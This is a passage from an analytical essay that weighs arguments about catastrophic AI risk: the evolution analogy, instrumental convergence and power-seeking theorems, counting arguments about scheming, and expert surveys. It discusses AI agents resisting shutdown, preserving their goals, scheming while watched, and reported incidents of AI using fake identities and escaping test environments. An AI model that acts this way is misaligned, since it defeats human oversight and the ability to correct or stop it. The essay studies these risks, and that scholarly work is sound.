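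The other conclusion is that AI's abilities may grow suddenly. Evolution took a very long time to produce the human brain, and human abilities then grew enormously in a tiny fraction of that time. Some researchers expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly grow much faster than training alone could improve them, while its good behaviour fails to keep up.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden growth in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution could pass on genes, but most of what an animal learned in its lifetime died with it. When humans began to pass on knowledge through culture, each generation could build on the last, and progress sped up enormously. AI training already retains what a model learns, so it has no similar loss to eliminate. Pope says a developer could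 reproduce this cause of the jump only by building a second learning process inside the AI, giving that process an objective that ignored human values and billions of times more optimisation power than the training process around it, and letting it run unsupervised.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because we could discard any case whose mechanism we understood and did not find in AI. In a comment on the *Response*, Pope defended his position with the example of a fictional carmaker, EVO-Inc, that uses landmines as hubcaps. EVO-Inc resembles other carmakers on the surface, but its decisions have such different causes that we can't use its record to predict what they will do.

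Pope is right that an analogy loses its force when we know what caused the outcome and know that the cause is missing from the target, but it is less clear that we know either of these things here. Many animals pass on information outside their genes, by teaching their young or by leaving them a dam or a burrow, so the bottleneck may have been looser than Pope supposes. AI systems might also get their own boost from building on one another's discoveries. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, which looks a little more like one learning process inside another than the methods of 2023 did. These points weaken Pope's case that the analogy is worthless, though they are not evidence that a jump will happen.

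Pope's point about culture does not affect the conclusion about goals, which depends only on a process that selects for results and never directly for motives. The relevant difference for goals is that evolution had no foresight, while developers choose the training data, test the model and correct what they dislike. They also give a model far more feedback than evolution gave any human. These are reasons to expect a model's goals to match what it was trained for more closely than human goals match what evolution selected for, though nobody can say how closely. The human case proves that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that wants another, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

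### Humans and other species

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide. If intelligence explains this, AI systems more intelligent than us might one day have the same power over us. This analogy is the usual support for Hinton's claim that a less intelligent party generally cannot control a more intelligent one.

The claim is only partly true even of humans and other animals, the source of the analogy. People have driven many large animals to the edge of extinction, but they have failed to get rid of rats. Individual intelligence also doesn't explain human power by itself, because a lone person in a forest has little advantage over a leopard. People owe their position largely to cooperation, tools and accumulated knowledge. This does little to weaken the analogy, since AI systems could cooperate and share knowledge too, perhaps more easily than people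 do.

A more damaging difference is that gorillas did not design humans, train them, test them or control their energy supply. Defenders of the analogy can reply that these advantages last only as long as people can tell what their systems are trying to do and can still switch them off. That seems right, but the argument then depends on whether people can detect bad goals and shut systems down, and the gorilla case provides no evidence on either. Other analogies support the opposite conclusion, such as Hinton's own comparison to a mother and her baby, or the comparison to corporations, which people keep in check with laws.

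### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the picture of it as a separate species. They allow that its effects could be enormous, and stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. But they expect the economic and social effects to take decades. Even if researchers invent a method quickly, companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work before they can use those products well.

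This similarity is clearly relevant to a conclusion about the economy, because hospitals and courts that were slow to adopt computers will probably be slow to adopt AI for many of the same reasons. It is less relevant to a conclusion about catastrophe. A company could use AI to speed up its own AI research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it, and the resulting system might be dangerous before most of the economy had adopted its predecessor. Unlike electricity, AI agents also pursue goals.

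Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's more recent paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), partly answers the point about research. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. They note that most existing tests use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

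This is better evidence than the comparison with electricity because it examines whether AI research itself has a bottleneck. A new model could overturn the result within months, so the plan to repeat the trials matters.

Even a successful analogy would leave considerable reason to worry. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. Someone could agree that AI will most likely develop like electricity and still think there is a 20% chance that it will not. So the analogy is a reason to reject the forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe, but not the claim that the risk is too high to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, but this concerns how to respond to the risk rather than how large it is.

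A well-chosen analogy can also mislead people for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* warns that a bad analogy may become entrenched because researchers start to construct data that fit it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks this area is full of broken metaphors and blames them on both panic over rogue minds and utopian hype. People keep proposing new comparisons, such as Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's treatment of AI as a social technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). A sensible precaution is to state in advance what would count against an analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor try to do this with predictions that could reveal whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

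### From a general theory to a new case

Macagno and colleagues trace modern argumentation schemes back to Aristotle, who treated a general principle as a source of premises for particular arguments. Similarly, in an argument from theory, the theory supplies the rule that if a system meets condition A, B will happen. The argument has the same form as an argument from cause to effect.

An assessor should ask whether the theory is true in the form the arguer uses, whether the new case meets the theory's condition, and whether something else in the case might prevent the predicted outcome. She should also check that the outcome the theory predicts is the same as the one in the conclusion, because the two often differ in arguments about AI and power.

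The best-known theory of this kind is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. An agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi will calculate fewer of them if someone switches it off, and more if it controls more computers.

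Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three claims of increasing strength under this one name:

| Claim | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals |
| Goal pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity |

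An argument for catastrophe must establish catastrophic goal pursuit, but the example about pi supports only goal realisation. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that being a billionaire would be useful to him, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth to him. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply makes an assumption about the agent's desires, which the theory was supposed to do without.

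### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to replace intuitions about power with mathematics. They model an agent in a world with a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the greatest possible total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

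They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there on average, over the different reward functions it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total discounted reward from s under the best policy, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

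Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down has to stay in that one state, where the average reward is 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent in a room with two states can stay in either one forever, so it will pick the better one. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so its power is 2/3.

These figures depend on the assumption about rewards. For example, an agent that values only being shut down has most power when it is shut down. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result that does not depend on which rewards are likely. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and that every option on the left has a counterpart on the right, which also offers further options. Whenever the rewards make left better, swapping the rewards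 of the matching states makes right better. At least as many reassignments therefore favour right as favour left.

The same reasoning covers shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run and can settle permanently in any of ten states, including shutdown. If all ten rewards are different, shutdown has the highest reward in exactly a tenth of the ways to reassign them among the states, and the optimal policy avoids it in the rest. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, in which a player who doesn't die immediately can end up in thousands of other ways.

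This result answers critics who think that anyone who expects an AI to resist shutdown must be confusing machines with people. Turner and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, although Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results about power to nearly optimal policies. "Most" reward functions means most reassignments, each counted equally, though some may be far more likely than others in practice. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

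### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish catastrophic goal pursuit. An agent might avoid shutdown so that it can keep saving whales. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's own goals, so whether it would be bad for people if an AI had more power depends on the AI's goals.

He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments of rewards favour going there. If real agents would go, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If real agents would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and treat them as another form of shutdown, then the number of available states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also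 undermines the original argument about shutdown. A defender might say that real-world options differ in ways an agent would care about. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what agents value, and counting states cannot support it.

Thorstad's remaining objection, which seems the most important, is that an agent acts on the values it has, so other assignments of value matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reassignments of his values under which he would harm her, but doesn't make him any more likely to harm her. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection when they note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they suspect that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. The disagreement is therefore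 about how reliably training produces acceptable goals, which no theorem about reassignments can settle.

### Gallow's test with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires, an assumption that many defenders of the theory would welcome. He asks what she would probably do if she were perfectly rational. If she has only two options, each is equally likely to suit her better. If she has three or more, or faces a series of choices, he finds three biases in her likely choices.

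Sia leans towards acts with predictable results. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to outcome W, Gallow measures predictability by

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

‖P‖ equals 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results. When Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, our uncertainty about how much she will value an act is proportional to ‖P‖. An act with a more predictable result is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst on her list. Since she chooses the best, she is more likely to choose such an act. The effect can be small. In one example with three acts, her probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

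Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get the first prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes instead of a single fixed one. If her values for the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, she will prefer to keep her desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes this item on Bostrom's list on different grounds, arguing that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

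Finally, Sia prefers acts that give her more choices later, and this preference can work against self-preservation. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. A Sia with random desires will probably play, because roulette leads to more possible choices.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. He also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

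Gallow's result weakens the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to grab power. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that the goals developers actually want would do so. Many random desires are no easier to satisfy with more resources, but companies will pay for systems that pursue long, ambitious projects, for which money and computers are useful. Anyone who makes this reply has to give up the idea that we don't need to know anything about an AI's goals. Gallow concludes that researchers should study what desires future systems are likely to have, if they have any.

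### Counting arguments

Some people argue directly from the number of possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the basic argument. A superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless we have good reason to think that training strongly selects for those goals, the AI will probably have a different one. The researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version about scheming, which holds that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers because a schemer could have almost any ulterior goal, while a non-schemer's motives must be benign.

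Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that counting arguments treat all possibilities as equally likely, an assumption that often leads to absurd results. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth of them do, because 0.5³ = 0.125. Both assumptions seem to represent the same ignorance about the cubes' size, yet they give different answers. Goals are even harder to count, because nobody knows what should count as one goal. Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems have inner goals separate from their behaviour.

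They then apply the same pattern of argument to a case we can check. There are far more ways for a neural network to fit its training data and fail on new data than to do well on both, so a counting argument would predict that trained networks almost always fail on new data. In fact, they routinely succeed. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a similar comparison with the creationist argument that evolution could never have produced a working protein because hardly any of the possible proteins work.

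One reply is that engineers had to work out how to stop networks from failing on new data, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for scheming. A stronger reply is that the new data in these tests resemble the training data, and a schemer would do well on them too, because it would behave differently only when it expected to get away with it. Success on ordinary tests is therefore about equally likely with or without scheming, and should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability of scheming. Gyges's comparison has a similar limit. Natural selection finds proteins that work because it selects for function. Training selects for behaviour that earns a high score, and the worry is that both good and bad motives can produce such behaviour.

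Given these replies, a modest version of the argument holds. If many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training, we cannot infer from that behaviour alone which goal a system has. This is a good reason not to assume that it has the intended goal, but it does not justify putting the chance of a bad goal at 90% or at 9%, because that chance depends on which goals training tends to produce.

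### From a possibility to a probability

A single well-understood case can show that something is possible, provided nothing we know of rules out the same cause in AI. The evolution of human goals meets this standard. To get a probability from analogies, an assessor would need either a set of source cases that weren't chosen for their outcomes, so that she could count how often the result occurred, or direct evidence that the cause operates in AI systems. Direct evidence is usually easier to get. The trials of AI research by Kapoor and colleagues are an example of such evidence on the reassuring side.

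A theorem establishes its conclusion only where its assumptions hold. For instrumental convergence, we lack evidence about what goals trained systems have and how far they will go to achieve them. Thorstad cites early experiments in which simple agents learned the wrong goal. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys. He doubts that language models would make such mistakes, because they understand so much about morality. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

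A model's answers to questions are weak evidence of how it will act when given a task and internet access. The model that Britain's AI Security Institute caught using fake identities could presumably have explained why deceiving people is wrong, and so could the AI agents that broke out of their test environments. So we can no longer assume that moral understanding and safe behaviour go together. But these incidents fall well short of catastrophic goal pursuit. A system cutting corners to finish its assigned task might act the same way as one seeking power for later use, so the incidents do little to help us distinguish the two.

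A more informative experiment would give the same model many unrelated tasks and vary whether extra access, money or protection from shutdown would help with each. If the model took these things only when they helped, and stopped when told to, that would be evidence of goal pursuit within limits. If it took them regardless of the task and hid this, the stronger forms of instrumental convergence would become more probable. Repeating the experiment on successive models would show whether better training was making the behaviour rarer or only harder to detect. Nobody can safely test a system by giving it a real opportunity to disempower humanity, so any probability for that case will still have to be extrapolated from milder ones.

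## Arguments from expert opinion

Few people have the time or training to check a theorem about power-seeking or run an experiment on an AI model, so most rely on experts, who disagree enormously. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Since people can cite an expert for almost any estimate, an assessor needs a way to decide how much weight each expert deserves.

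### The scheme and its six questions

Walton gives argument from expert opinion this form:

- E is an expert in a field that includes claim A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore, A is plausibly true.

Walton attaches six critical questions to it:

1. Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
2. Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. Opinion: what did E actually say, and does it imply A?
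4. Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable as a source?
5. Consistency: do other experts agree with A?
6. Evidence: what evidence is E relying on?

Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover and called the number a wild guess, so anyone who reports that "Hinton says AI will take over" has changed his claim. He is an expert on neural networks, but whether governments and companies will keep control of AI is partly a question about politics. Many experts disagree with him. His main public evidence is the general rule that less intelligent parties don't control more intelligent ones, which readers can assess for themselves.

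Even survey specialists can misreport what experts said. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Readers of its report *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that one question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, rather than to predict the progress itself. The institute revised the report. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to a later summary, denying that superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) were "bullish" about AI overtaking them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but anyone can check its complaint against the full survey report.

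### Expertise on an event that has never happened

People usually become experts by getting feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but nobody has had this kind of feedback about an AI catastrophe.

Field found that many AI researchers are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Safety researchers know those ideas well, but some presumably chose the field because they already found the arguments convincing. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most of the evidence for it comes from forecasts of geopolitical events no more than two years ahead. People counted as experts can also have very different knowledge. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60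 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

An engineer can estimate the chance of a meltdown in a new type of reactor, even if one has never happened, because she knows how often its pumps and valves fail. An assessor can also divide a claim about AI catastrophe into parts and consult people who have had feedback on each one. Machine-learning researchers have had feedback on how fast AI improves, and security specialists on how often attackers get past a company's defences. Nobody has had feedback on how a system much smarter than people would behave, so an expert's opinion on that part deserves only as much weight as the argument supporting it.

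Experts and superforecasters both underestimated the speed of AI progress in one early test. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI models reached gold in 2025 and several systems got perfect scores in 2026. This is some reason to expect new abilities sooner than these groups predict, but a single question is weak evidence and doesn't show whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe is better.

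### What the surveys asked

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question asking for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A journalist could accurately report either figure and give readers quite different impressions. The answers are also three years old, and the question didn't specify a date by which the outcome would have to occur.

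The organisers of a public event at Harvard University later asked their audience an adapted version of this question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. The organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from, whereas AI Impacts had let people write any number. Nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two results came from the wording and how much from the audience.

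The 2022 tournament gives better evidence of how wording affects estimates, because the same groups answered questions about two different events. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, but a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%.

Two newer figures are compatible because they concern different events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The 272 experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. As IDM's *AI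 Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains, a catastrophe in that study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify on financial losses alone. The MIT figures are a serious warning, but they provide little evidence about the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

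### Timelines and risks

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive is different from a forecast of disaster, though people often treat them as the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP panellists' answers, given in April and May 2026, to questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

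None of these numbers is a probability of catastrophe, so an argument from an early date to a high risk needs a further premise about what AI will do once it arrives. In the same survey, the superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than the experts but were also more optimistic. About 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with about 58% of experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI.

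### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. Most of the concerned participants were recruited through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or through the wider effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online, and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's views.

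The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, since each group could state the other's arguments well. Such small changes are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a clear change of belief.

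The groups were much closer on some other questions:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

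Almost all the disagreement was therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The definition of existential catastrophe also excludes a future in which large numbers of people survive under permanent AI control, so the sceptics' 0.12% estimate does not cover that outcome.

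Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these would be settled by 2030. One of the questions expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a representative pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but she thought a yes was only 1% likely. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect to change her mind much, because even a 10% chance of moving to 1% would account for her whole estimate.

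Each group would learn most by 2030 from whether people like themselves changed their minds. The concerned group's median would be 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, and 32% if they didn't. The sceptics' median would be 0.1% either way. They would learn most from superforecasters changing their minds.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to weigh the evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps and compared AI to the arrival of humans among other species. The sceptics trusted the record of slow change and doubted that a long chain of predictions would come true. Critical questions about analogies and theories address this disagreement more directly than another forecast would.

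### Progress on the cruxes

One crux was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or one of a few other famous problems in mathematics, by 2030. The concerned group thought this 10% likely and the sceptics 20%. AI has since become much better at research mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that within a few months AI agents found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. But the participants' forecasts imply that even a solution to one of the famous problems should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

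Another crux was whether an AI system would beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) finds that professionals are still ahead of individual AI systems on one leading scoreboard. On the crux about copying and shutdown, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can recreate programs that would take people weeks, but the crux requires all three abilities in real or closely simulated conditions.

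Resolving a crux might not change participants' estimates in the way they predicted. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some of them later lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI.

### Charges of bias

Critics accuse AI developers of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, and accuse sceptics of offering reassurance that suits companies opposed to regulation. These charges are undercutting defeaters, so they can weaken a statement as evidence but can't show that it is false.

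To use invented numbers, suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a certain danger is real. An independent researcher would warn of it 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so his warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises her probability to 25%. A company that profits from sounding powerful might warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 50% if it weren't. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and should raise her probability only to about 12%. The company's bias makes its warning much weaker evidence for the danger, but doesn't make it evidence against the danger. A critic who dismisses a warning as biased therefore has to establish that the speaker would probably have given it even if the danger weren't real.

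Bias from self-interest is hard to show when a developer's motives conflict. A developer could gain both by hyping its technology to investors and by reassuring regulators, so a critic who explains every statement by self-interest hasn't given a reason to discount any particular one. Comparing what the developer tells each audience would help. A warning that leads a developer to delay its own product deserves more weight than one that helps to sell it.

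A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argues that AI safety researchers have a personal stake in their view, since they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. Another commenter suspects special pleading if concerned people trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI. The second charge is easier to test. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This suggests a general difference in outlook more than attachment to one cause, though a general outlook can also be mistaken. A third commenter says concerned people rely on theory because anyone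 who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a poor guide.

A charge of bias becomes a mere personal attack when the critic uses it to conclude that the claim is false, or to avoid an argument that anyone can check. If a developer publishes an experiment in full, other people can repeat it, so the developer's motives matter much less. They matter most when the developer asks people to trust its account of tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

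### Ten experts and one argument

The number of experts who agree means little until we know whether they reached their views independently. Suppose again that a claim is 10% likely at first, and that an argument for it would survive careful scrutiny 60% of the time if the claim were true and 30% if it were false. An expert who examines the argument endorses the claim 90% of the time if the argument survives and 10% if it doesn't.

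A single expert endorses the claim with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 if the claim is true, and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, which raises the probability of the claim from 10% to 16%. If ten experts examine ten separate arguments of this quality and all endorse the claim, the ratios multiply to about 209, which raises the probability from 10% to 96%.

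Now suppose all ten examine the same argument. Their agreement makes it almost certain that the argument survives scrutiny, but an argument like this survives only twice as often when the claim is true as when it is false. The combined ratio is therefore about 2, and the probability is 18%, two percentage points higher than with one expert. If someone later finds a flaw they all missed, the support from all ten will disappear.

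Real experts fall between these extremes. The concerned participants in the collaboration came largely from overlapping professional circles, and the superforecasters shared methods and a habit of starting from past frequencies. Neither group therefore provided 11 independent judgements. The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which experts normally see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This can correct individual mistakes, but it makes the final answers less independent. An assessor can ask experts which argument persuaded them and what evidence they had before they heard it, then count the separate lines of evidence instead of the experts.

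### How far testimony should move a reader

A reader who hasn't examined the arguments should start with the estimates of broad groups of experts, because picking a single authority would let her choose her own answer. For extinction from AI by 2100, the 2022 tournament medians and the Metaculus figure range from about 0.4% to 3%. The researchers' median was 5%, but their question included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. A few percent is therefore a reasonable starting point for extinction, and somewhat more if the claim includes a permanent loss of control, though she should expect to revise it a good deal. She shouldn't move all the way to Yampolskiy's 99% or LeCun's zero, because equally qualified people reject both.

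A reader who has examined the arguments herself should not count them twice. In the example above, if she was certain that the shared argument survived scrutiny, she would already be at 18%, and no number of endorsements based on it should move her further. If she was unsure of her own reading, the experts' endorsements would still be evidence that she hadn't made a mistake. Experts can also have evidence she lacks, such as unpublished test results.

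Disagreement among people who know the arguments is harder to handle. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann, which holds that rational people with the same prior probabilities can't disagree if their final probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. The paper also notes that real people rarely have the same priors. The two groups in the collaboration clearly didn't, so the theorem doesn't require a reader to settle on a compromise between 0.12% and 20%.

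One of the commenters goes further, concluding that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records. Their resistance is some evidence against the argument, but it would be stronger evidence if their records covered events of this kind. A reader who finds the argument convincing should lower her confidence somewhat and look for the premise they reject. If they reject it based on something they have had feedback on, such as how slowly organisations adopt new technology, she should move her estimate much closer to theirs. If they just distrust long arguments, she can examine the weakest step herself.

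## Arguments from tests, trends and the absence of harm

"AI has never caused a catastrophe, so it never will" and "nobody has shown that advanced AI is safe, so it is dangerous" have the same form. In both, the arguer treats a lack of evidence for one claim as a reason to believe the opposite. Logic textbooks call this an argument from ignorance and usually list it as a fallacy. But people often reason this way without going wrong. A traveller who doesn't see Hatfield in a train's timetable has good reason to think the train doesn't stop there.

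### When a lack of evidence is evidence

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two arguments from a lack of evidence. One is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. The other is that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects, which may be quite a good argument if people have looked for them.

Let h be the probability, before any test, that the drug is toxic. Let n be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. Let l be its selectivity, the probability that it shows no such effect if the drug is harmless. If the test shows nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

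P(harmless | nothing found) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

Suppose h is 0.5 and l is 0.95. If the sensitivity is 0.9, finding nothing raises the probability that the drug is harmless from 50% to 90%. If the sensitivity is only 0.05, the test finds nothing just as often with a toxic drug as with a harmless one, and the probability stays at 50%. A fruitless search is strong evidence that something is absent only if the search would probably have found it had it been there. The argument about ghosts fails because nobody has a good test for them and few people thought them likely beforehand. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, conclude that the ghost argument is weak because of its content, since other arguments of the same form can be convincing.

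It also matters how complete the search was. Hahn and colleagues imagine an office picnic organiser who reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied, we learn nothing from this about Smith's plans. If everybody has replied, he is almost certainly coming.

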